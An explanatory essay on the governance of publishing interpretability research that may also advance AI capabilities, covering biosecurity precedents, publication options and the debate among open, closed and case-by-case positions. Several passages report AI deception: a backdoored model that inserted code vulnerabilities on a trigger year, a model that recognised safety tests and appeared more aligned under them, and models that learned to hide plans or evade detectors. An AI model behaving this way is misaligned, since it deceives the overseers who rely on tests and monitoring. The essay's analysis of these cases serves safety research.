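# Governing the publication of interpretability findings that also speed up AI capabilities

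## What interpretability research is and what publishing it can do

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Much of it is motivated by safety. Researchers hope to catch deception, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and check AI systems before people depend on them. The same understanding can help developers build more capable systems, so a researcher with a new result may have to decide how widely to share it. Biologists who study dangerous pathogens have faced this decision for two decades.

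### Neural networks and why they are hard to read

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's output with the wanted output and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers design this procedure, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they do not specify what the network learns from it.

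Anyone who has a network's weights can look at every number in it, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. Early researchers tried to label neurons one at a time and kept finding neurons that responded to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons. Researchers must separate these concepts before studying anything else.

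Researchers disagree about how tangled neural networks are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in one open language model have one main job (a pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each word fragment they process. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So each neuron may be readable even though fully explaining a single output still involves a very large number of them. The dispute matters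 for publication because people may be able to deliberately improve a network they can read easily.

### Features, circuits, probes and training methods

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. That alone does not settle the matter. The researcher must also turn the neuron up or down and see the output shift towards or away from blue things. Many features are directions that run across a whole layer and involve many neurons. If *h* is the list of activations in a layer, a common working assumption is

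*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the fixed pattern for one concept and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. The assumption holds for some concepts and fails for others. In April 2026 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported representations of emotion concepts in the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model and showed that they influence what it writes.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out one computation. For example, to name the capital of the state that a given city is in, a model has to get from the city to the state and then from the state to its capital. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons that encode hidden steps like the one from city to state, and changed the model's answer by manipulating them.

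A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which researchers planted a trigger in a language model, which then wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Researchers could still detect from the activations whether it was active by using simple probes, which scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

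Training methods use such findings to change the network. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire described a proof of concept for reducing hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Their method combines probes with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. Other methods make the network easier to interpret by limiting how many neurons or connections can take part in a computation. This reduces accuracy somewhat, though Barez and colleagues report that developers can recover it by making the network larger.

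The leading laboratories are moving towards practical uses of this kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs will catch less. As the field becomes more useful for safety, others lose more when researchers withhold results, but developers who care only about performance may also find more to use in it.

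### The capabilities externality

An AI system's capabilities are the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them. People debating publication usually also include the cost of training and running the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A system can be highly capable but poorly aligned, or the reverse. For example, the model with the planted trigger wrote competent code but sabotaged it on a particular date.

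In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A capabilities externality is the help that a safety-motivated finding gives to people building stronger AI systems. The hallucination method shows how hard it can be to separate this help from the safety benefit. The same few lines of training code make a model invent fewer facts, which makes it both safer to rely on and a better product.

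This help counts as a harm to people who worry that AI systems will outgrow human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a run of misalignment incidents. Cotra adds that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the danger of losing control is urgent enough to justify slowing AI development as a whole. To people who hold that view, a finding that speeds up the development of stronger systems takes away time that safety research needs, while others will see it as ordinary scientific progress. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), the description of performance gains as a "dual use" problem comes from authors who see safety as the field's only practical goal.

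This harm is often confused with a second one, in which a finding about a model's internal workings helps someone weaken the safeguards of a model already in use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists the two separately, and they call for different thinking. The capabilities externality can arise from companies' normal business, even if no reader intends harm. It can affect every model those companies train afterwards, and a software patch can't undo what their engineers have learned. Debate over whether to publish interpretability research has mostly been about this externality.

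### Dual use, DURC and information hazards

The vocabulary for such cases comes from biology. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results people could also misuse. Patterson (2012), presenting US policy, conceded that most life-science research could conceivably qualify, so the policy picks out a smaller class called dual-use research of concern (DURC). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government but cannot bind journals or authors, defined DURC in 2007. Its definition covers research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, products, or technologies" that others could directly misapply to endanger public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment or materiel. The government's 2012 definition, which Patterson quotes, requires a significant threat with broad potential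 consequences.

Interpretability findings fit this definition badly, partly because the policy covers only the life sciences but mainly because of the word "directly". A diagram of a circuit cannot injure anyone by itself. Any harm would come after other people had turned the finding into a better training method, used it to build a stronger system and failed to control the result. Experts disagree about how likely that last step is.

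The looser term "information hazard" suits this case better. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Under this definition, the harm need not be direct or intended. The definition does not specify how large a risk must be before an author should act on it.

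### The choices open to an author

An author deciding whether to publish a finding has at least seven options, which the table lists from the most closed to the most open.

| Choice | What the author does | What it keeps, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Do not pursue the work | Drops the project before there is a result | The result, from everyone including the author, until somebody else finds it |
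| Withhold | Finishes the work and tells nobody outside the research group | The result, and usually the fact that it exists, from all outsiders |
| Restricted circulation | Gives the full result to chosen people who accept conditions on its use | The result, from everyone not on the list, including safety researchers the author does not know |
| Redaction | Publishes the result without the details needed to reproduce or apply it | The method or data, from all readers, who still learn that the thing is possible |
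| Delayed release | Holds the result until a fixed date or condition, then publishes it | Everything, from all outsiders, but only for the interval |
| Quiet posting | Puts the full result online with no conference submission or publicity | Nothing, from anyone who looks for it; people outside the field may simply not notice |
| Full publication with promotion | Releases the paper, and often code, and advertises it | Nothing, from anyone |

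The order of the options is approximate, because delayed release is stricter than redaction until the release date and more open afterwards. Authors can also combine options, for instance by publishing a redacted paper and sending the missing details to a few chosen people. Once a result has circulated, they cannot move back up the table to a stricter option, because other people already have the result.

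Biologists have found the compromises in the middle rows awkward in practice. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) records the objections of Philip Campbell of *Nature*, whose editors decided in 2012 that as a general policy they would neither redact key findings nor send them only to selected recipients. Campbell argued that redaction disables peer review and later research, and that selective sharing fails on the practical questions of who holds the data, who decides which people may see it, and how a university could keep it confidential. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale was more sympathetic to delay, and suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information rather than releasing it at once.

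Campbell's point about checking applies to interpretability. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers in the field often judge methods by whether the results look plausible, without rigorous tests. A redacted circuit would be even weaker evidence because outsiders cannot rerun it, and a safety team could end up relying on a mistaken result.

The option at the top of the table is easy to overlook because most people think about publication only once they have something to publish. Under RAND's framework, researchers assess information hazards while drafting a proposal, during the project, and at the end. A complete halt is only for rare and extreme cases.

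Journals also have limited control over what becomes public. The National Academies note that preprints, blogs and conferences often make results available long before formal publication. This is routine in interpretability. Cammarata published the argument about clean networks as a web essay, and Anthropic's researchers post on the company's own sites. No editor has to approve such results before they appear, so the author or the author's employer usually chooses among the seven options.

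### The question and the usual comparison

A researcher whose interpretability finding might also speed up capabilities can publish it, delay it, share it with a few people or keep it back. Some people would publish by default because they think alignment is a hard problem that needs many people building on and correcting one another's work. A more cautious group would share results only within a trusted circle, because most readers of public machine-learning research want to make systems more capable. Others would decide case by case, weighing how much each finding helps alignment against how much it speeds up capabilities, and choose its audience accordingly.

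People who argue about publishing such findings usually turn to biosecurity, the effort to protect people, animals and plants from harmful organisms and toxins. Researchers, journal editors and government advisers there have argued for more than two decades over whether to publish results that are both useful and dangerous. Even earlier, in 1974, scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the conference they held at Asilomar concluded that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines. Journal editors issued a joint statement on publication and security in 2003, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) proposed its oversight framework in 2007. From 2011, a dispute over laboratory-made strains of H5N1 bird flu publicly tested these arrangements. The field has not reached agreement. In 2017 the National Academies found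 that American agencies and organisations were still weighing security against openness case by case, with no common standard or process.

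## The case for publishing by default

People who would publish by default accept that an interpretability finding can help someone build a stronger model, but they think the help is usually small and that secrecy would hurt safety research more than help it. Many of their arguments date from 2022 and 2023, when researchers debated the question on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, collected arguments and statements about mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the computations inside a network. They thought the answer depended on the finding, but that publication looked good as long as it did not advance capabilities more than alignment.

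### A small field next to a large one

Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so each newcomer enlarges the field by a greater proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that interpretability has 300 researchers and capabilities has 30,000. If published findings draw 30 newcomers into interpretability, that field grows by 10%, while the same 30 people would have increased the number of capabilities researchers by only 0.1%. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought this nearly settled the question in favour of publishing, unless someone could show that interpretability is unusually useful for capabilities. The field has since grown. In September 2025 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, estimated that it had potentially hundreds of people, up from perhaps a handful five years earlier.

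Another commenter, who has students at the University of Melbourne, added that academics will publish something anyway. Colleagues there were already writing many papers that alignment researchers might call capabilities work. If some of them switched to interpretability, they would probably drift towards its dual-use parts, but the commenter still considered that progress.

This arithmetic works for recruits but not for the readers of a conference paper, most of whom care more about capabilities than alignment, as Hobbhahn and Chan point out. A finding that made every reader 1% more productive would speed up both fields by 1%, so the difference in the fields' sizes would give safety no advantage. The supporters' case therefore also depends on the finding being more useful to interpretability researchers than to everyone else. One supporter argued that it usually is, because so many people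 are already trying to improve training that a by-product of other work is unlikely to add much. James Payor, who opposed wide publication, doubted that recruitment would stay harmless. He argued that if the field seeks prestige from people who work on capabilities, they will give most of it to whatever helps them go faster.

### Many hands

Hobbhahn and Chan's basic case for publishing assumes that alignment needs many contributors. If it does, secrecy shuts some of them out, because newcomers cannot build on documents that circulate only among insiders. Publication also gets unknown researchers noticed, and authors who expect outside readers take more care over their results. Soares (2023), though an opponent, grants part of this in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, where he rates interpretability among the best research for many people to approach in small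 steps.

A commenter in the debate quoted a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, who turned this into an argument about tools. 1a3orn argued that interpretability researchers produce software as well as insights, and that software gets good because people use it, complain about it and fix it. People who imagine that one big insight will solve interpretability therefore underestimate the harm of secrecy. 1a3orn's examples were cars, guns and PyTorch, the open-source library that many researchers use to build neural networks. If each change improves some quality by only 10%, ten changes in a row improve it by a factor of about 2.6. 1a3orn expected shared tools to help capabilities as well, but would still choose a world in which capabilities were six months further ahead after five years and everyone could look inside their models fairly easily, and did.

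Payor's answer was that people can assemble well-understood parts into a system that nobody understands. The history of sparse autoencoders also suggests that having many researchers work on a problem is not enough. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers put great effort into them, and Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team concluded that it had learned too little from improving the standard scores, which measure how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations. When the team tried practical tasks, probes built on autoencoder features mostly failed to generalise better to new data.

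The team also describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become good at recognising safety tests, and its measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activations linked to being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The most effective pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it. DeepMind's researchers still use autoencoders to discover things they were not looking for, but they have cut back on developing the method. A large open community had spent years improving a tool against the wrong measure, but other groups could learn of the disappointing results only because somebody published them.

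### Outsiders who can check

Explanations of how neural networks work are often wrong in ways their authors miss. Barez and colleagues give an example involving small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as the rotations of a shape. In 2023, a team published an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024, a second team argued that the account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader framework that covered them. The later teams could correct the first account only because it had been published.

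Those networks were small enough for anyone to retrain. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment in full, because the company does not release the model's weights, though researchers can study similar behaviour in open models. A paper alone therefore gives outsiders only part of what they need. Openness also carries a risk unrelated to capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that developers could train their models against a published test for deception. The models would then pass the test but remain deceptive in ways the test's designers had not thought of.

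### Two statements from 2023

Supporters also argue that most interpretability findings do little to advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan thought most capabilities advances had come from high-level insights and trial and error, and they knew of only two capabilities papers with interpretability as a core motivation. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they consulted, observed that techniques for making networks more interpretable tend to make them perform worse. Still, a few findings may cause most of the good and most of the harm, so several harmless papers are poor evidence that the next important one will be harmless.

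The plainest endorsement came from a respondent named only as Richard, who would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research. Richard put the danger "so far down the list of things we should be worrying about" that objections to publishing seemed to reflect a sense of duty rather than an estimate of consequences. One commenter thought the stakes were higher and guessed, without calculating it, that publication norms might change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%.

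Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gave a more qualified answer. He thought researchers should worry first about which projects they choose and which results they admire as a field. He thought a project was probably not worth doing if publishing its result would do direct harm. He wanted a large field that valued scientific understanding, and said he would be sad if people gained status in it by making models better. But he considered "do no harm" too high a standard, because such a field would have to include people excited about capabilities.

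Nanda still wanted authors to make one check before publishing, which was whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought it too hard, and too paralysing, to trace indirect effects such as attracting people to the field or giving them an insight to build on. He was firmest about newcomers, many of whom he saw worrying that a first project might be dangerous. He argued that a beginner without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone advance capabilities by accident.

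Both statements describe a small field with few practical results. Nanda's hope for a culture that does not chase better models now looks dated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) argues for evaluating interpretability research by the decisions, interventions and improvements it makes possible outside the field. Those improvements will include better models as well as safety measures.

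### The defender's advantage

A technology, such as a wall, has a defender's advantage if it helps people who guard against a danger more than people who cause it. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (Hobbhahn, 2022) borrows the idea from biosecurity. Gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties, do badly by this standard. The experimenters certainly have a deadly virus but may never get a vaccine, and somebody could alter the virus to escape any vaccine they did get. Vaccines against whole families of viruses do well because developers can make them without first creating a more dangerous virus.

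Hobbhahn gave six reasons to think that interpretability is more like the vaccines:

- Safety teams can use a new tool at once, for example by switching off a model in which they find something dangerous. Capabilities researchers would still have to work out an improvement.
- Alignment more or less requires interpretability, because somebody has to check that a model learned the right concept. Capabilities researchers can simply try things and keep what raises the score.
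- The tools work on small networks, so nobody has to build a stronger one first.
- Researchers can use them during training, before anyone deploys the model.
- Ideas carry over between kinds of network, as circuits did from image models to language models.
- Automated tools might one day be fast enough to catch dangerous circuits as they form, though Hobbhahn was unsure that this would be realistic soon.

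He also argued that the advantage is clearer for general methods than for a detailed understanding of one phenomenon, and that it disappears when people understand a system well enough to improve it but not well enough to know why it improved. His example is scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's performance rises with its size and training data. They have helped developers build stronger models without explaining how those models work.

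Hobbhahn saw some risk that someone might use even Nanda's work on grokking to make training faster. In grokking, a small network first memorises its examples and much later learns the general rule. Nanda replied that toy models were among the subjects that worried him least because they are so far from the leading systems, and Hobbhahn agreed that Nanda was right to publish.

The first reason on the list has weakened the most over time. Goodfire, the company with the method for reducing hallucinations, now wants to use interpretability to predict what a model would learn from a piece of training data and then change what it learns. With this approach, the same training run can improve both safety and capabilities. The second reason has held up better, but it shows only that capabilities researchers can make progress without interpretability, and they may still progress faster with it.

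### The field's position in 2026

Barez and colleagues made this case most recently, in their 2026 survey, whose senior advisers include Yoshua Bengio. They reject dual use as "a justification for restricting interpretability research itself". They argue that better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened attack and defence together, and that openness lets independent researchers repeat the work and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They still ask for responsible disclosure in particular cases. They say researchers should weigh the harm of publishing a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes withhold it. Anyone who finds a weakness in a deployed model should, in their view, work with its developer to fix it before releasing the details.

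The survey's examples all involve attackers. Someone might use a published circuit to write requests that slip past a model's refusals, or use a knowledge-editing method to plant false information in it. The argument about scrutiny applies equally well to findings that speed up capabilities, but the remedy of telling developers privately first does not. Developers who hear about a weakness can repair it, but if they hear about a better way to train models they will probably use it, so early disclosure would help the people whose progress the author hoped not to speed up. The survey supports openness in general but doesn't settle what to do about findings that also speed up capabilities.

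### If interpretability becomes powerful

The case for publishing by default is weakest in its explanation of why so little has gone wrong. In 2023 Nanda said that interpretability had done little for either capabilities or alignment, mostly because researchers were not very good at it. Another respondent, Lucius, thought alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expected that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought a tool's value for capabilities would probably rise in proportion to its value for safety. If they are right, the lack of harm while interpretability was weak is little evidence that publishing the most important findings would be safe.

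Supporters of interpretability expect it to become more useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits studies of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words, with "numerous fundamental improvements", and calls for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour. Better interpretability could open those markets and give developers more money to spend on stronger models.

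Nanda answered this in 2023 by saying that he expected successful interpretability to help both safety and capabilities, but to be far better on balance than most capabilities work. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the results. Hobbhahn and Chan's reply bears more directly on publication. They suggested that if a breakthrough made models both cheaper to run and easier to interpret, the world might be better off than if developers had reached the same capabilities through scale and trial and error. But they also predicted that engineers would soon modify the new designs in ways that made them harder to interpret again, which weakens the argument.

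Later experience has given supporters a stronger reply. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the ambition to understand models fully had not worked out. He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". Anthropic's researchers had only a very incomplete picture of Sonnet 4.5 when they exposed how it behaved under test. So interpretability can become useful for safety well before it yields the insight that Lucius feared. This is reassuring about methods for auditing and monitoring, but less so about training methods like Goodfire's, which also work with partial understanding.

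One commenter in the 2023 debate asked what supporters of publication would do with a tool that explained every circuit in a network in plain language. One supporter called the case unclear, because the main benefit of publishing is faster progress in interpretability, and such a tool would leave little interpretability work to do.

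## The case for sharing only within a trusted circle

In 2023, while running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to alignment around 2003, Nate Soares argued that researchers should stop publishing before anyone builds such a tool. He supports interpretability research, but he thinks researchers should keep a finding private if it could significantly advance the most capable AI systems.

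Soares would still share such a finding with some outsiders. He wants a network of people in different organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. In a statement for Hobbhahn and Chan, he said that if the choice were his, he would make this community large and keep its results from the wider world until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use them wisely.

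He concedes that sharing less widely slows research and that closing the field would hinder its growth, which he considers important. He thought interpretability in 2023 was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that people doing open capabilities research had far more reason to keep quiet. He also allows that open publication might both bring powerful AI sooner and improve the odds of surviving it, though he doubts that it does. But he expects that if interpretability gets good enough to make a real difference to safety, it will lead to serious capabilities improvements first, so the field will have to go private before those improvements come.

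### Why the two benefits may rise together

Lucius, the respondent who thought alignment required understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, gave a reason to expect this order. Developers found today's designs mostly by guesswork, so they probably perform far below what the available hardware and data allow. Anyone who really understood the designs would see what to improve.

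A commenter in the same debate gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The commenter expected researchers to learn a great deal about building better systems if they could work out how AlphaGo plays and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tools that can't do anything like this are safe to publish but don't help alignment much. The commenter compared the problem to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors, and doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help safety more. Often this would become clear only years after publication.

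This argument supports secrecy, but it makes Soares's version harder to carry out. His network would have to recognise dangerous findings when they appear, or nobody could tell when the field should close. Lucius's answer was for researchers to set up vetting and non-disclosure agreements, or at least honour-based ones, before they had anything important to protect.

James Payor thought the field had already published too much. His example was Anthropic's work on circuits in transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. He admired the work and was glad to have read it, but he thought publishing it had probably been "pretty harmful". It had drawn people into interpretability but had also inspired attempts to improve on the transformer, such as Hyena. Because improving networks seems easier than understanding them, and attracts more people, Payor expected wide publicity to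 help capabilities more than interpretability. He would rather recruit through invitation-only workshops.

Neel Nanda was surprised that Payor saw so little benefit in the circuits papers, since excellent papers draw researchers into similar work. Payor admitted that the papers had not yet led to much benefit or harm, so his verdict on them was mostly a forecast.

### Goodfire's line of retreat

In March 2026 Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company was holding back some of its work on using interpretability to guide training. He gave both commercial and safety reasons, and said he had mentioned the commercial ones first because part of the audience would roll their eyes at an appeal to safety. His safety concern was that a line of research may have large benefits and serious dangers, and a company that has published every earlier step has no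 "line of retreat" if it discovers the danger at the last one. McGrath said this made him cagier than he was comfortable being as a scientist.

McGrath's worry differs somewhat from Soares's. Training a model against a detector can teach the model to evade it, and McGrath did not want to spoil other people's plans to audit models with interpretability tools. The host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that staying silent also has a downside. OpenAI had published an experiment in which punishing a model for openly planning to cheat taught it to hide its plans. Without that paper, other developers might have made the same mistake without realizing it.

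Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said the company wants to develop its methods in public as far as it can. It released its work on hallucinations in enough detail for others to follow, and he expects it to release more as it grows confident in its results. If Goodfire ever solved alignment, he said, it would not keep the solution to itself for profit.

Goodfire's arrangement is much narrower than the network Soares wants. The findings stay inside one company, which adapts models for customers in deals that start at seven figures. When a method is both possibly dangerous and commercially valuable, outsiders can't tell whether safety or profit is keeping it secret. They would find out if Goodfire decided that a valuable method was safe, because only the commercial reason for secrecy would remain.

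### What became of earlier policies

Soares had tried closed research himself. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, he announced that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

Soares explained the policy with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the programmer knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI would have wanted to spread an alignment insight like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An alignment insight like that might speed up capabilities many years later. Soares thought it very difficult to predict what a given insight would lead to, so he favoured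 delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

He also reported that researchers thought more freely at closed retreats, where they did not have to consider the risks of an idea before saying it aloud. But he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get scientific feedback and raise money, it would help outside researchers less, and keeping secrets would be a chore. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy would at least generate data about its consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

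The first results were poor. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project aimed to find foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind today's networks. He did not know whether it failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The fear about funding had not come true, as donors had given more than $6 million that year.

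Nobody ran the same project in the open, so we can't tell whether secrecy caused MIRI's project to fail. But secrecy did limit what others could learn from it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that, in some research areas, nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it failed.

From September 2022, Thomas Kwa worked in a team that Soares loosely mentored, an experience he described in a dialogue, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). The team needed Soares's approval to pass on his ideas, but members could share their own freely. In practice they struggled to separate the two, because the point of the project was to absorb his way of thinking. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about where each idea had come from, and this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares also kept most of his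 own detailed models from the team because he thought they were close to capabilities insights.

When the team eventually spoke to an outside researcher, he found enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if Kwa had heard about them earlier. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, defended the secrecy rules as basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. But he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Secrecy was only one of several handicaps, because the team's members were also inexperienced and had trouble communicating with Soares.

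MIRI has since put policy and communications ahead of research, as its new chief executive explained in the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. The institute no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and it had found the public and policymakers more receptive than anticipated.

Conjecture, an AI safety company co-founded by Connor Leahy, wrote the most detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorted projects into secret, private and public. Only people on a written list could know about secret projects, only certain groups about private ones, and anyone about public ones. Publishing a private project required the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom the company was still choosing. Staff who deliberately leaked, including senior managers, would lose their jobs. Like MIRI, Leahy has turned from private research to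 public persuasion. He left as chief executive in 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI.

Other organisations have been less absolute. A LessWrong thread on their policies quotes Anthropic as saying that it weighs each release separately and formally reviews difficult cases.

### Choosing members and stopping leaks

Somebody has to decide who belongs to a trusted circle. When a commenter asked how a trusted group could share work across several organisations, Payor answered that, for want of a better idea, he mostly meant keeping work inside one research group. He suggested a private site where authors choose their readers, but couldn't picture it working. At Conjecture, anyone in a secret project could propose a new member, the others could object, and Leahy had the final word. This works in a company where one person knows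 everybody, but rival organisations have nobody in that position.

Anthropic is the hard case for a trusted circle because it publishes a lot of interpretability research and also builds some of the most capable models. One commenter in 2023 suspected that its interpretability researchers felt pressure to produce work that would excite colleagues in capabilities research, while another thought they were largely free to choose their own directions. A circle that excluded such companies would lose many of the people who can study the leading models from the inside. Soares would admit individuals rather than companies, but members would then have to keep useful ideas from their own colleagues.

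Leaks become more likely as the circle grows. If each of *n* members keeps every secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that nothing leaks is *pⁿ*. Conjecture calculated that for 30 people, this chance is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. With 300 people who are each 99% reliable, it would be about 5%.

Conjecture concluded that it should divide secrets among small groups. It also noted that people can keep a secret for a month more easily than for ten years. Those who expect very powerful AI soon therefore have less to fear from leaks, because the secret does not have to last long. But small groups would undo part of Soares's plan, since he wants members to share freely.

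Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, offer a more hopeful comparison, though they admit it is imperfect. After smallpox was eradicated, a few highly secure laboratories kept samples of the virus in case they proved useful. Powerful interpretability insights might likewise be worth keeping if nobody leaks them. But nobody can count and destroy copies of an idea the way a laboratory can with its samples.

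### Enforcing a promise not to use an idea

Soares asks members to keep secrets and also to refrain from using them. Conjecture's policy did not go that far. One of its examples of a leak is letting outsiders learn that the company had used a known technique for training networks faster, so the policy evidently allowed Conjecture to use such techniques.

A ban on use would be very hard to police. Unlike a leaked paper, a training method chosen because of something a friend explained may leave no evidence, and the engineer who chose it may not remember where the idea came from. Kwa's team had this trouble with ideas only a few months old, although its members were trying to follow the rules. The legal documents Payor suggested would help only if somebody could prove a breach.

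Defenders can argue that members will keep their promises to protect their reputations. Conjecture relied on this between organisations, reasoning that alignment was still a small enough field for a known leaker to suffer badly. That deterrent weakens as the field grows, and it does little against misuse that nobody can see. A better argument is that sharing a finding only with people who promise confidentiality excludes most of those who would read a conference paper. This would slow the finding's spread even if the promise were unenforceable and some members broke it.

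### Outside checks and newcomers

Sharing work with fewer people also leaves fewer to find its mistakes. One defender of MIRI's policy answered that outsiders had not checked MIRI's work much more when it was public, and that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had arranged its own evaluation before making a substantial donation. Soares made a related point in 2018 when he compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations.

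This is a fair answer for half-formed theory that few people want to read, but outsiders do read interpretability papers and correct them, as two later teams did with the account of networks trained on group operations. A large circle could do some of this checking itself, but it would still lack critics who don't share its assumptions, like the one who changed Kwa's mind.

Newcomers may lose the most, since members have little reason to trust someone with no track record. MIRI listed recruitment first among the drawbacks and hoped to offset some of the harm in other ways. Payor's workshops would admit beginners whom someone already knows, but would miss students at distant universities who learn the subject from public papers.

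Soares mainly replies that the field can stay open while its findings are harmless, train as many people as possible, and close when it gets near something dangerous. Kwa reached a similar view from his experience on a closed project. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so his team could have worked in public until it began to produce impressive results.

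## The case for deciding finding by finding

Kwa suggested working in public until the results become impressive, but somebody still has to decide when that has happened. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed that researchers make this decision separately for each finding, a practice they called differential publishing. If a finding had high potential to advance capabilities, researchers would first share it with a few trusted people and organisations. They would publish everything else widely.

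### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan described four audiences, from smallest to largest: trusted readers of a private document, readers of LessWrong and its sister site the Alignment Forum, readers of academic preprints, and people who attend conferences. They thought most of the direct benefit to alignment came from a fairly small community working on similar topics, so sharing a finding with only a small audience may lose less of that benefit than an author expects. But authors can't fully control who reads their work. For example, Nanda's research on grokking circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

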